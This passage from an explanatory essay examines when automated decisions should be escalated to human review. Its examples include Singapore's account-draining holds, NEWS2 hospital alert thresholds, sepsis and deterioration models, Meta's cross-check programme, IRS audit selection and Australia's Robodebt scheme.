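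The fraud rate describes a provider's whole business rather than one payment, so the rules also require a check of each payment for signs such as unusual spending or an abnormal location. The rate also includes payments that went through the extra step, so if that step prevents fraud, the rate will understate fraud among exempt payments. No payment goes to a reviewer under this rule, because losing the exemption only means more work for the payer.

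In November 2025, EU legislators provisionally agreed on a Payment Services Regulation to replace the directive on which these standards are based. The European Commission's original proposal left new authentication standards to the European Banking Authority, so the figures in the table may change.

### Singapore's limit on draining an account

Singapore's banks compare a transfer with the customer's balance as well as with a fixed amount. In October 2024, the central bank announced that banks would have to block suspicious transactions of more than S$25,000 or hold them for 24 hours, according to The Star's *Financial institutions, telcos to be accountable to scam victims* (2024). The seven largest retail banks extended the safeguard to all digital transactions on 15 October 2025, under terms set out in the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15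 October 2025* (2025).

The rule protects personal accounts with at least S$50,000. It applies when a transfer would bring total withdrawals over the past 24 hours to more than half of the balance. The bank then holds or rejects that transfer and every later one. For example, if S$30,000 leaves a S$100,000 account in the morning, a S$25,000 transfer in the afternoon would bring the total to 55%. The bank stops the second transfer, but the first has already gone through. Regular standing payments and bills to recognised organisations are exempt.

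A customer with S$60,000 reaches the limit at S$30,000, while one with S$1 million can move S$400,000 without a hold. The rule treats the share of savings being moved as part of the stakes, but it excludes customers with less than S$50,000, for whom a smaller loss could be just as serious. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *FAQs On Banks’ Enhanced Fraud Surveillance Safeguards Against Rapid Account Draining* (2025) explain that a lower threshold could produce too many false alerts, and that other fraud checks cover smaller accounts.

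When a bank holds a transfer, it notifies the customer, who has 24 hours to cancel before the money leaves automatically. The transfer usually doesn't go to bank staff. Customers who can't wait have to verify the transfer with the bank, in some cases at a cash machine. If the bank rejects the transfer instead of holding it, the customer must verify it before trying again. Customers can't approve a recipient in advance.

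The delay is meant to give victims time to realise they are being scammed. *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* (Gan, 2026) reports that 79% of Singapore's scam cases in the first half of 2025 involved transfers that victims made themselves. Gan Kim Yong, who chairs the central bank, said that even sophisticated software has difficulty telling these transfers from ordinary ones. That is a good reason to use the amount as well. But a scammer who keeps the victim convinced for a day can still get the money, because nobody else has to look at the transfer before the bank releases it.

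The delays also affect genuine customers. Fintech News Singapore reported complaints, including one from someone moving money to their own account at another bank. The rule still applies in that case because banks can't verify who owns an account elsewhere. Gan acknowledged some inconvenience and said a substantial number of the transfers banks flag turn out to be legitimate.

The rule can be worthwhile even if a high share of its alarms are false. Suppose a hold costs a genuine customer S$20 in inconvenience and leads 30% of scam victims to cancel. Holding transfers of S$60,000 is then worthwhile if more than about one in 900 is a scam. The calculation changes if the delay makes someone miss a share purchase or the deadline for a deposit on a home.

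Gan gave no figure for the losses the rule had prevented. The Association of Banks in Singapore credited the major banks' security measures with averting S$78 million of losses in the first seven months of 2025, but that was before the wider safeguard began. Singapore is also looking for a better estimate of which transfers are scams. *Singapore working towards industry-wide AI system to detect scams across banks* (Zaidi, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the central bank would begin a study for such a system early in 2027.

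## What acuity triggers do for patients and to staff

Hospitals also use fixed limits to decide when a person must step in. The limits apply to acuity, which is how urgently a patient needs care. Staff or software judge acuity from measurements such as pulse and blood pressure, using a rule that combines them into one score. When the score exceeds the limit, a nurse or doctor must go to the bedside. Acuity is only a forecast of harm, and every alert takes a clinician away from other patients.

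### How NEWS2 turns vital signs into a call for help

The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) sets out NEWS2, the standard score in UK hospitals. Staff score each of six measurements from 0 to 3, depending on how far it is from normal, and add two points if the patient is receiving extra oxygen.

| Measurement | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
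| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer, 25 or more |
| Oxygen saturation of the blood | 96% or more | 94–95% | 92–93% | 91% or less |
| Extra oxygen | No | – | Yes | – |
| Systolic blood pressure | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less, 220 or more |
| Pulse per minute | 51–90 | 41–50, 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less, 131 or more |
| Consciousness | Alert | – | – | Newly confused or not fully responsive |
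| Temperature, °C | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0, 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less |

Some patients with chronic lung disease have a lower oxygen target, so their oxygen is scored on a separate scale. The total NEWS score determines who must come to the patient and how often staff repeat the measurements, according to the Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017).

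| Total | Repeat measurements | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least every 12 hours | Routine monitoring |
| 1–4 | At least every 4 to 6 hours | A registered nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to escalate |
| 3 points on one measurement | At least hourly | The patient's medical team reviews the case |
| 5–6 | At least hourly | Urgent assessment by a clinician trained in acute illness |
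| 7 or more | Continuously | Emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills |

A hypothetical 68-year-old man is in hospital with pneumonia. At 10:00 only his temperature of 38.2°C is abnormal, so he scores 1. At 14:00 he takes 22 breaths a minute (2 points), his oxygen saturation is 93% (2), his pulse is 96 (1) and his temperature is 38.4°C (1). The total is 6, so the nurse asks for an urgent assessment, and a doctor gives him oxygen and antibiotics. By 16:00 his saturation has risen to 96%, which removes two points, but being on oxygen adds two. His systolic blood pressure has also fallen to 98 (2), which brings the total to 8, so the nurse calls the emergency team, although no single measurement has scored 3.

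Staff who are worried about a patient can escalate whatever the score. Under later guidance from the Royal College of Physicians, a patient with a new score of 5 or 6 should be assessed within 60 minutes, unless staff have already set a different threshold.

### What the score measures

NEWS2 adds up points from a fixed table and doesn't measure model uncertainty, so the total doesn't show how likely it is to be misleading. For example, a patient with an undetected internal bleed and normal vital signs scores 0, the same as a patient who is ready to go home.

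The total mixes the chance of a bad outcome with its severity, so it isn't a probability either. A higher score means both that deterioration is more likely and that the patient's body is already further from normal. The score also gives little indication of how much harm a review could prevent. Some people with chronic illness score 5 on an ordinary day, and a doctor who visits them may find nothing to change. Under the expected-loss rule, a patient whose score has just risen from 1 to 5 might deserve the visit more.

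### Why most alerts are false

England's National Health Service made NEWS2 compulsory for adults in acute hospitals in 2019. Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study*, calculated how many alerts NEWS2 would cause at a large hospital in Birmingham, using 100,362 admissions from November 2018 to July 2019. Staff there recorded NEWS2 but still received alerts based on an older score.

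An event in this study was a death or an unplanned move to intensive care within 24 hours of a score. The researchers left out patients for whom doctors had decided against resuscitation, a group that accounted for 88% of deaths outside intensive care. The remaining patients had 580 events in 258,678 patient-days in hospital, or about one every 446 patient-days.

| Lowest score that triggers an alert | Events caught | Alerts followed by an event | Alerts per 100 patients a day, first score only | Alerts per 100 patients a day, every score |
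|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66% | 0.7% | 20.8 | 117.6 |
| 5 | 46% | 1.9% | 5.3 | 37.6 |
| 7 | 26% | 4.0% | 1.5 | 12.9 |
| 9 | 13% | 6.5% | 0.4 | 4.4 |

The second and third columns use only each patient's first score of the day. Staff took an average of 4.5 scores per patient a day, so the real system would catch some events later in the day, but it would also produce the many more alerts shown in the last column. Around the usual thresholds, catching another tenth of the events doubled the number of first-score alerts.

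Most alerts are false because events are rare. The first score was below 5 on 94.8% of days without an event. In 100,000 patient-days, there would be about 224 events, and a trigger of 5 would catch about 104 of them. It would also produce about 5,200 false alerts, so only about 2% of all alerts would be true. Even a score that caught every event, with the same rate of false alarms, would raise that share to only about 4%. On a ward where events were ten times as common, about 17% of the original trigger's alerts would be true.

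As the trigger gets lower, the added alerts also become less useful. In the Birmingham data, lowering it from 7 to 5 caught another 115 events and added 9,969 alerts, or 87 for each extra event. Lowering it from 5 to 3 caught another 115 events but added 347 alerts for each one.

If each response takes an hour, answering every alert at a trigger of 5 would occupy 7.8 full-time clinicians for every 100 patients. Answering at most one alert per patient per day would occupy 2.6. Pankhurst and colleagues therefore opposed applying the national threshold uniformly at their hospital. They feared that alerts would take staff away from routine rounds and from patients with worrying symptoms, even though the score alone catches fewer than half of the events.

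The Royal College of Physicians had already weakened one trigger for this reason. The first version of the score, from 2012, treated 3 points on any single measurement as seriously as a total of 5. In one analysis, this added 40% to the workload and detected only 3% more bad outcomes. In Birmingham, adding the single-measurement trigger to a total of 5 would have caused about 400 more alerts for each extra event detected. On a 24-bed geriatric ward, adding it to a score designed for older patients would have caused only about 14 more alarms per extra event, according to *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)*. The two studies counted different events, but the gap suggests that a trigger that wastes time across a whole hospital can still suit one ward.

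### What ward staff do with the alerts

Staff can lose trust in a trigger that goes off too often. *Abandoning the National Early Warning Score in our district general hospital* (Mylrea Lowndes, Mercer and Robinson, 2014) describes this at a 500-bed hospital in Torquay. The original NEWS noticeably increased the number of patients flagged for escalation. Staff thought the increase was unwarranted, and their loss of faith in the score became a potential danger in itself.

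Staff can also filter the alerts. *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* (Gonem, Lemberger and colleagues, 2024) covers respiratory patients in Nottingham outside office hours. All 765 admissions included at least one recorded task for possible deterioration, so these patients were sicker than average. Experienced nurses watched the scores for the whole hospital and decided which patients the on-call doctors should see. Of 8,971 sets of measurements that scored 5 or more, 586 (6.5%) led to an urgent medical review. Another 101 reviews followed scores below 5.

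Staff were not necessarily wrong to leave those alerts unanswered. Doctors changed treatment after 58% of all reviews, but after only 38% of those at a score of exactly 5. The share was larger at both higher and lower scores. Gonem and colleagues suggest that staff sometimes called a doctor at 5 because the protocol said to, whereas a call at a lower score meant that a nurse was worried. Nurses also seemed to respond to changes that NEWS2 leaves out. Among patients on the most oxygen, 16.0% of measurements led to a review when their need for it had just risen, compared with 4.7% when it was stable.

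About 24% of the patients who had an urgent review died in hospital, compared with 7% of the others, so the nurses were mostly picking out the sicker patients. The study can't show whether a review would have saved any of the patients who died without one, because some of them may have had no further treatment options.

Hospital records can also make staff look less responsive than they are. *Nurses' Communication of Their Critical Thinking, Clinical Reasoning and Clinical Judgement* (2026) asked nurses about escalations that were missing from patients' charts. In 15 cases the nurse had escalated but forgotten to write it down, in 13 they had decided not to escalate, and in six they hadn't known an escalation was due. Triggers for a medical emergency almost always led to a call.

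Staff followed the protocol much less closely with patients who came to serious harm. In *Barriers and facilitating factors related to use of early warning score* (2017), staff at one hospital had followed the whole protocol in only 12 of 144 serious adverse events, and monitoring was late in 81%. Because these figures cover only serious adverse events, they don't show how often staff follow the protocol in general.

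### Epic's sepsis model

Software can calculate a patient's risk from far more data than NEWS2 uses. Epic, which makes electronic health records, sells a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that outside tests of the first version found AUCs ranging from 0.47 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

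Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022, which it trains on local data, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) reports a test of this version on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. The AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, but a low share of alerts were true and the alert burden was high. The model ranks patients well, but false alerts outnumber true ones because most patients don't have sepsis. The paper advises hospitals to test the model on their own patients and to silence some alerts.

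Many tests of such models use only one number per patient, such as the highest prediction during the stay, so they don't measure how many alerts staff would have received.

### Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses

Early warning scores can predict deterioration without preventing it. *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units* (2025) notes that neither systematic reviews nor randomised trials have found a clear clinical benefit from NEWS or similar scores. Kaiser Permanente's programme in Northern California is one of the more encouraging exceptions, although it was not tested in a randomised trial.

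*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar et al., 2020) describes a model that scores patients every hour from vital signs, laboratory tests, existing illnesses and other records. It raises an alert when the estimated risk of death on the ward or an unplanned move to intensive care within 12 hours reaches 8%. This score is an actual probability, and it is close to a measure of the model's uncertainty about leaving the patient on routine care. Because both outcomes are grave, ranking patients by this probability also roughly ranks them by expected loss.

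The alerts go to specially trained nurses at another location, and ward staff don't see them. These nurses read the patient's records and then contact a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and calls the physician. The physician can start emergency treatment, arrange a move to intensive care or ask for palliative care. The rapid-response nurses are on duty 24 hours a day and have no regular patients.

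Kaiser introduced the programme at 19 hospitals in stages between August 2016 and February 2019. Escobar and colleagues compared 15,487 hospital stays in which the patient reached the alert threshold after the programme began with 28,462 in which the patient reached it before the programme was running. Within 30 days, 15.8% of the first group and 20.4% of the second had died. After adjustment for illness, age and trends over time, the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). The researchers put the absolute difference at 3.8 percentage points, or one death avoided for about every 26 stays with an alert, and estimated that the programme prevented about 520 deaths a year (range 209 to 831).

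The evidence has several weaknesses. Only the first three hospitals started in random order, and practical considerations determined the order of the other 16. The study also found no consistent changes in treatment that could explain the lower death rate, so it couldn't rule out a broader improvement in how the hospitals worked. The patients had insurance and belonged to an unusually integrated health system.

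### CONCERN and nurses' own worries

CONCERN, a newer system, uses patterns in nurses' record-keeping to predict deterioration in the next 24 hours, because nurses tend to record additional information about patients who worry them. It shows a green, yellow or red icon in the patient list that nurses and doctors see when they log in. The icon doesn't interrupt anyone, and staff can open it for details.

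In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 74 units at four US hospitals to show the icon or not. Escalation policies stayed the same in both groups. Across 60,893 hospital stays, 181 patients died in the group with the icon and 265 in the smaller group without it. NEJM Journal Watch gives these rates as 0.55% and 0.95%, or one death avoided for every 250 patients. The adjusted risk of death at any given time was 36% lower with the icon, and the risk of sepsis was 7.5% lower.

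Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 25%. This may be how the system helped, if staff moved patients before it was too late, but it also used more intensive care beds. The extra transfers could also account for part of the fall in recorded deaths, because the analysis followed each patient only to the first serious event, and a patient who died in intensive care after an unplanned transfer would count only as a transfer. Patients also moved between units with and without the icon, which makes the two groups harder to compare.

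Even so, this is stronger evidence than a comparison of scores on past data, because the units that saw the icon were chosen at random. The trial's result also agrees with the Nottingham finding that nurses' calls about patients with low scores often led to new treatment.

### What the successful programmes had in common

Escobar and colleagues contrast their results with two earlier studies. Bedoya and colleagues tested an automated version of NEWS and found no change in deaths or intensive care admissions. The number of alerts frustrated clinicians, and ward nurses largely ignored the score. In a randomised trial by Kollef and colleagues, clinicians saw alerts from a more complex model. Patients had shorter stays, but deaths didn't fall. That trial was much smaller than Kaiser's study, so it could have missed a modest effect.

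Triggers differ in how many alerts they raise to catch a similar share of events. Kaiser's model catches 49% with about 2.8 alerts per 100 patients a day. NEWS2 in Birmingham needed 5.3 to catch 46%, even counting only the first score of the day. The comparison is rough because the patients and event definitions differed. But a model that uses more information can raise fewer alerts for the same benefit, and *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (2026) notes that NEWS2 omits age, frailty and laboratory results.

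A screening step can also save time. Suppose a bedside review takes 60 minutes and a remote nurse can read a patient's records in ten. Screening 100 alerts takes 1,000 minutes, so it saves time overall if the nurse can safely dismiss at least 17 of them. If the nurse dismisses half, the total falls from 6,000 minutes to 4,000. But if the nurse also dismisses some true alerts, those patients miss a bedside review they needed. Kaiser could spread the cost of its remote nurses over 21 hospitals, but Escobar and colleagues warn that many hospitals could not do the same.

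Screening doesn't seem to be essential, since CONCERN had none. But staff didn't have to respond to CONCERN's icon, so it didn't need screening to protect them from interruptions. Both programmes therefore avoided sending ward nurses a stream of alarms.

The response to an alert also matters. *Why do healthcare professionals fail to escalate* (2021), a synthesis of 18 studies from seven countries, found that hospital governance and how the rapid-response team responds were among the main influences on whether staff call for help. Kaiser Permanente created a detailed protocol and gave rapid-response nurses time to follow it. It credits the results to workflow and staff cooperation as well as to the software. CONCERN added no new protocol, but its hospitals already had escalation policies.

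Staff can use a risk score without waiting for an alarm. CHARTwatch, a Canadian programme, combines alerts with a set plan for high-risk patients. Its nurses also used the risk information to decide whom to monitor and how to assign patients to nurses, according to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (2026).

None of these studies changed the threshold, screening, response and staffing separately, so a hospital that copies only Kaiser's model or only its threshold can't count on the same reduction in deaths.

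### When a miss can be fatal

Defenders of a sensitive trigger can reply that a false alarm takes an hour of a clinician's time, while a missed patient may die. The expected-loss rule supports them up to a point. With NEWS2 in Birmingham, it took about 52 reviews to find one event at a trigger of 5. If each review takes an hour at £60, and catching an event prevents a death one time in 20, that comes to about £62,000 per death prevented. A health service might well pay that, even though 98% of the alerts are false.

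However, the threshold should be chosen by marginal cost, not average cost. Under the same assumptions, lowering the trigger from 7 to 5 costs about £104,000 for each additional death prevented, and lowering it from 5 to 3 costs about £416,000. Someone can accept the first change and reject the second while believing that every missed patient matters.

The £60 also leaves out the delay to other patients. A hospital can't hire an extra doctor in the middle of a night shift, and another patient may be getting worse unseen while the doctor on duty answers a false alarm.

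Frequent alerts can also reduce the benefit of each one. Suppose staff answer 80% of alerts at a trigger of 7 but only 40% at a trigger of 5, and ignore the rest at random. In the Birmingham data, they would reach about 122 events with the higher trigger and 107 with the lower one, so the lower trigger would protect fewer patients. The lower trigger would protect more patients only if the share of alerts staff answer fell by less than 43%. Experienced nurses don't ignore alerts at random, so the real loss would probably be smaller.

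Extra staff can ease this conflict. At Kaiser's hospitals, dedicated nurses answered the alerts. Among ward patients who triggered no alert, the risk of death was 3% lower with the programme, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers therefore found no sign that attention to the flagged patients had increased deaths among the others.

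## Whose losses count as stakes

Any rule that escalates decisions by stakes has to specify whose losses count, and this determines whose cases reach a person. For example, when a false alarm on a hospital ward was priced at £60, that figure excluded losses to the patients who had to wait while the doctor answered it.

### Four scales of harm

Suppose a thief takes $300 from a bank customer who lives on $1,200 a month, and the bank's software wrongly refuses a refund. The sum is trivial to the bank, but it was the customer's food money for the month. The table compares this error with three others the software could make on the same day.

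| Wrong decision | Amount lost | Share of the customer's monthly income | Direct loss to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to refund a $300 theft to a customer with $1,200 a month | $300 | 25% | None |
| Refusing to refund a $5,000 theft to a customer with $40,000 a month | $5,000 | 12.5% | None |
| Refunding $2,000 to a customer who invented a theft | $2,000 | None | $2,000 |
| Reporting an innocent customer to the police | None at first | None at first | None |

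A bank with time to review only one case will choose the $5,000 theft if it ranks cases by the amount lost, the $300 theft if it ranks them by what the customer can afford to lose, and the invented theft if it ranks them by its own losses. If it puts people's rights first, it will choose the police report, which could lead to an arrest.

A dollar matters more to someone with less money, so economists sometimes weight losses by income. The UK Treasury's *Green Book* (2022), a guide to appraising public spending, suggests dividing the median income by the person's income and raising the result to the power of 1.3 to get the weight. If the median is $4,800 a month, the $300 loss counts as about $1,800 and the $5,000 loss as about $320. Counting every dollar equally is simpler and doesn't require the bank to know its customers' incomes. If the bank weights losses, it may mistake someone with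 a second account elsewhere for a poor customer.

An organisation can measure its own losses most easily, and it pays for the reviewers. But a rule based only on the bank's losses would never send either of the wrongly refused refunds to a person, because both refusals save the bank money. Amazon's formula for investigating orders has a milder form of this problem, because it counts a genuine customer's annoyance only as far as it costs Amazon money. Regulators can bring a bank's losses closer to its customers' losses by making it compensate the customers it wrongly turns away.

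Rights are hard to convert into money. The laws on human review described earlier protect them by category instead, so the bank can't use those laws to decide which of two police reports to check first.

### Meta's lists of protected accounts

Meta's cross-check programme keeps a post up for extra human review after software or a moderator decides that it breaks the rules. Normally, Meta would remove the post or cover it with a warning. Unlike Meta's ordinary review queue, cross-check is meant to prevent the harm of removing a post by mistake.

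Meta's cross-check programme dates from 2013, according to the company's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*. Staff listed accounts, pages and groups for which a mistaken removal seemed especially risky, based on the type of user, the number of followers and the subject. Until September 2020, most employees could add to the lists. By October 2021, the lists covered about 660,000 users and other entities, including politicians, publishers, human rights defenders and valuable advertisers.

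A post by a user on Meta's cross-check list could go through up to five reviews before Meta removed it, according to the Oversight Board's 2022 *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*. Meta set up the board to examine its moderation decisions. After the initial finding of a violation, a team for the user's region reviewed the post, and then a specialised team that could make exceptions, for example for newsworthy posts, did the same. Difficult cases could go on to a group that included legal and communications staff, and then to the company's leaders. If any reviewer found no violation, the process ended and the post stayed up.

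Requiring two reviewers to agree before a removal reduces wrongful removals but leaves more harmful posts up. If each reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, wrongful removals fall from 10% of harmless posts to 1%, while the share of harmful posts that stay up rises from 10% to 19%. That is a reasonable trade for a war reporter's account but a poor one for an account that keeps posting abuse.

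### The ranker and the varying number of reviewers

In 2021 Meta added a second route into cross-check, which became available for every user's posts in early 2022. A program called the cross-check ranker selects posts using five factors:

- how sensitive or topical the subject is
- how severe the penalty would be
- the chance that the removal is a mistake
- the post's predicted reach
- the sensitivity of the account.

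The chance of a mistake measures model uncertainty, and the other factors mostly describe stakes. The ranker therefore resembles an expected-loss rule for wrongful removals.

Being on a list still helped, because the lists largely determined an account's sensitivity and reviewers had to handle listed accounts first. If nobody reviewed a post chosen by the ranker within two to four days, Meta applied the original penalty. In early 2022, reviewers found no violation in 70% to 80% of the ranker's posts they examined. For listed accounts, the share ranged from 30% to 90% over the previous year. The Oversight Board concluded that Meta was probably removing many harmless posts that nobody reviewed in time.

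A separate system, Dynamic Multi Review, sends a case back to more reviewers and follows the majority decision. Meta varies the number of reviews with how fast the post is spreading, how many views it has and how much harm it could contribute to, such as possible sexual exploitation. These factors concern the people who see the post rather than the importance of the person who wrote it. If each reviewer is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time and a majority of five 94.2%. At $1 a review, going from one reviewer to three is worthwhile if an error costs more than about $21, and going from three to five if it costs more than about $43. The number of reviewers should therefore rise with the stakes, though each increase improves accuracy by less.

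### What the Oversight Board found

Meta graded the sensitivity of listed accounts partly by how much trouble a mistake would cause inside the company. The "extremely high severity" tag meant that a complaint might reach the chief executive or chief operating officer, so a wrongful removal counted as more serious if the user had access to an executive.

The Oversight Board found that Meta's cross-check programme appeared to serve business interests more directly than human rights. The United States and Canada accounted for 9% of Facebook's monthly users, but 20% of the listed entities and 42% of the posts reviewed through the lists. Average revenue per user there was about 12 times that in the Asia-Pacific region. These figures alone don't prove that revenue caused the imbalance, since North America also has many accounts with international audiences. But Meta did use advertising spending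 or revenue as one criterion for listing businesses. It also had a dedicated team to enrol government officials, but no comprehensive system for finding the journalists and human rights defenders it cited as reasons for the programme.

Decisions on listed accounts took more than five days on average. The average was about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 days for Afghanistan and Syria, and one decision took 222 days. Meta's target for the regional team was 12 to 120 hours, depending on severity. Judging by how quickly engagement faded in Goldstein and colleagues' study, most of a harmful post's audience would have seen it long before the average decision.

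Meta said the posts that waited longest were those it had classed as less severe. However, the board described a case in which a video on a famous footballer's account showed intimate images of someone without their consent. The video stayed up for more than a day and was viewed 56 million times, according to press reports. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog. It removed the video but didn't disable the account, though it told the board that disabling the account was the normal penalty.

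Meta gave the board no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones. It relied on the overturn rate, the share of posts in which reviewers found no violation. A high rate could mean that reviewers were correcting many mistakes, or that they were being lenient towards powerful users. Meta could have told these apart by having other reviewers judge a sample of the posts without knowing who had written them.

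### Meta's defence and its changes

Meta defends cross-check by arguing that some wrongful removals affect far more people than others. Deleting a large group by mistake can cut off millions of members, and removing a reporter's post about an attack can keep news from the public. Some dissidents also need protection from opponents who file many false reports. Meta says that reviewers apply the same rules to everyone, and that the ranker, rather than the lists, selects most of the posts.

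These are good reasons to give some posts extra review, but weaker reasons to leave every listed user's post up in the meantime, because the people a harmful post hurts also have something at stake. Hiding a post for an hour while a person checks it would limit both harms, if Meta had enough reviewers to finish in that time.

The board made 32 recommendations. In its published reply, Meta agreed to implement 11 fully and 15 partly, declined five and was still assessing one. It promised to clear the backlog for listed accounts and, where possible, to separate accounts listed for business reasons from those listed in the public interest. It said it already removed some extremely severe posts while they awaited review. It refused to mark protected accounts publicly, arguing that this would help people target them or exploit the system.

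Meta also declined to report how many views harmful posts received while cross-check delayed their removal. With that figure, outsiders could compare how much the programme harms other users with how much it protects the listed ones.

### Cross-check in 2025 and 2026

*Meta's cross-check list grew 59-fold to 799,000 US accounts by 2025* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta's US cross-check list held 13,500 accounts, groups, pages and other entities in November 2020 and more than 799,000 on 29 August 2025. The lists already covered about 660,000 entities worldwide in October 2021, so much of the growth may have come early, or the counts may use different definitions. The totals don't show how many posts reviewers now handle or how long the reviews take.

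The figures emerged in a lawsuit by the state of New Mexico, which accused Facebook of deceiving its users. In recorded sworn testimony shown in court in September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg said the rules were the same for everyone and that he had not seen the list. He couldn't say whether Meta had adopted the board's recommendations. Law360's *Zuckerberg Testifies List Of Kid-Glove Users Not A Problem* reports that he strenuously denied the list undercut the company's public statements about removing harmful posts.

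The jury found against Meta, and in October the judge imposed a $25 billion penalty. Rijo reports that the longest passage of the written judgment is about cross-check. But the case was largely about privacy, and accounts of the verdict on moderation differ. *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections* (Schuettler, 2026) reported that the state had failed to prove that Meta made false claims about removing harmful content. Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* reported that jurors found Meta had lied about subjects including hate speech and misinformation. *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (Schuettler, 2026) reported that Meta's chief legal officer expressed confidence that the company would win on appeal.

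### How the measure of loss decides who is audited

Tax authorities face the same choice of scale when they decide which returns a person should examine. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) worked with the US Treasury and the IRS to test several ways of choosing these returns, using taxpayer records and audits from 2010 to 2014. Some of the audits were random, so they also revealed errors in returns the IRS wouldn't normally have picked.

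When a model predicted only whether a taxpayer had underreported, replacing a simple model with a more flexible one shifted audits from high-income to middle-income taxpayers. When models predicted the amount of underreporting instead, audits shifted substantially towards high-income taxpayers, and revenue rose. Standard fairness adjustments to the yes-or-no models could reduce some of the differences between income groups, but they did less for both fairness and performance than predicting the amount did, and they sometimes made performance much worse.

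Black and colleagues found that focusing narrowly on the return for each dollar the IRS spends can shift the burden of audits back towards people with lower incomes, whose audits are usually cheaper.

| | Low-income return | High-income return |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of underreporting | 90% | 30% |
| Tax owed if so | $500 | $50,000 |
| Expected recovery | $450 | $15,000 |
| Cost of the audit to the IRS | $50 | $5,000 |
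| Recovery per dollar the IRS spends | $9.00 | $3.00 |
| Cost of the audit to the taxpayer | $250 | $3,000 |
| Recovery per dollar that both spend | $1.50 | $1.88 |

Ranking the tax returns by the chance of an error selects the low-income one, while ranking them by expected recovery selects the high-income one. Ranking by recovery per dollar of IRS spending selects the low-income return again, because $5,000 would pay for 100 such audits and recover $45,000. But those audits would also cost the 100 households a total of $25,000 in time and advice. When taxpayers' costs are included, the high-income audit recovers more per dollar.

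Later research found a similar effect on racial disparities. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2023) estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, although the agency doesn't collect data on race. Most of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. In the paper's simulations, selecting returns by total underreported tax would not have led to higher audit rates for Black taxpayers. Trying to minimise audits that find nothing tended to raise those rates, as did focusing on wrongly claimed credits.

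The conflict between revenue and fairness may also be smaller than a single year's figures suggest, because people often pay more tax in the years after an audit. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2023) includes these later payments and estimates that an extra dollar spent on audits brings in more than $12 from the top tenth of earners and about $5 from the bottom half.

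In September 2023, Danny Werfel, then head of the IRS, told the Senate that the agency would substantially reduce mail audits of people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit and certain similar credits. It planned to examine more high-income taxpayers instead. That work requires experienced auditors, and in June 2025 the National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent office within the IRS, reported that the agency's workforce had shrunk by 26% in a few months.

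### When one flaw causes many small losses

All of these scales can miss a serious problem if the operator applies them to one case at a time. One example is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019 and was meant to find people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Its software averaged a person's annual income from tax records over the year's 26 fortnights and compared that average with the income the person had reported while on benefits. If the average was higher, the person had to explain the difference or repay the supposed debt. Officials had previously done more of this checking themselves, for instance by asking employers for pay records.

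Averaging income gives the wrong answer for anyone with irregular work. Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earns nothing and correctly claims benefits for the other half. The software spreads the A$26,000 over the whole year and treats the student as having earned A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$400, it calculates an overpayment of A$300 a fortnight, or A$3,900 in total, even though the student owes nothing.

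In 2021 an Australian federal court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million of it. The average claim was roughly A$4,100. A rule that sent only claims above A$10,000 to an official would have let a typical claim through, and a rule based on model uncertainty could not have flagged any claims, because the software only did arithmetic. The harm to individuals could still be severe. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report, heard from mothers whose sons had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

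Individual appeals didn't stop the scheme either. In 2017 a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government accepted those rulings without appealing and kept using the method on other people. A human had found the error in each case, but nobody with the power to stop the scheme treated the rulings as evidence about the other claims.

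### Reviewing cases in groups

The remedy is to give a group of similar cases its own stakes and have people review a sample of it. A group can consist of all the decisions that depend on the same rule, data source, document template or version of a model. Let *n* be the number of cases in the group, *q* the chance that they share a flaw, *f* the share of cases that the flaw would make wrong and *L* the loss from each wrong case. The expected loss for the group is

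*q* × *n* × *f* × *L*.

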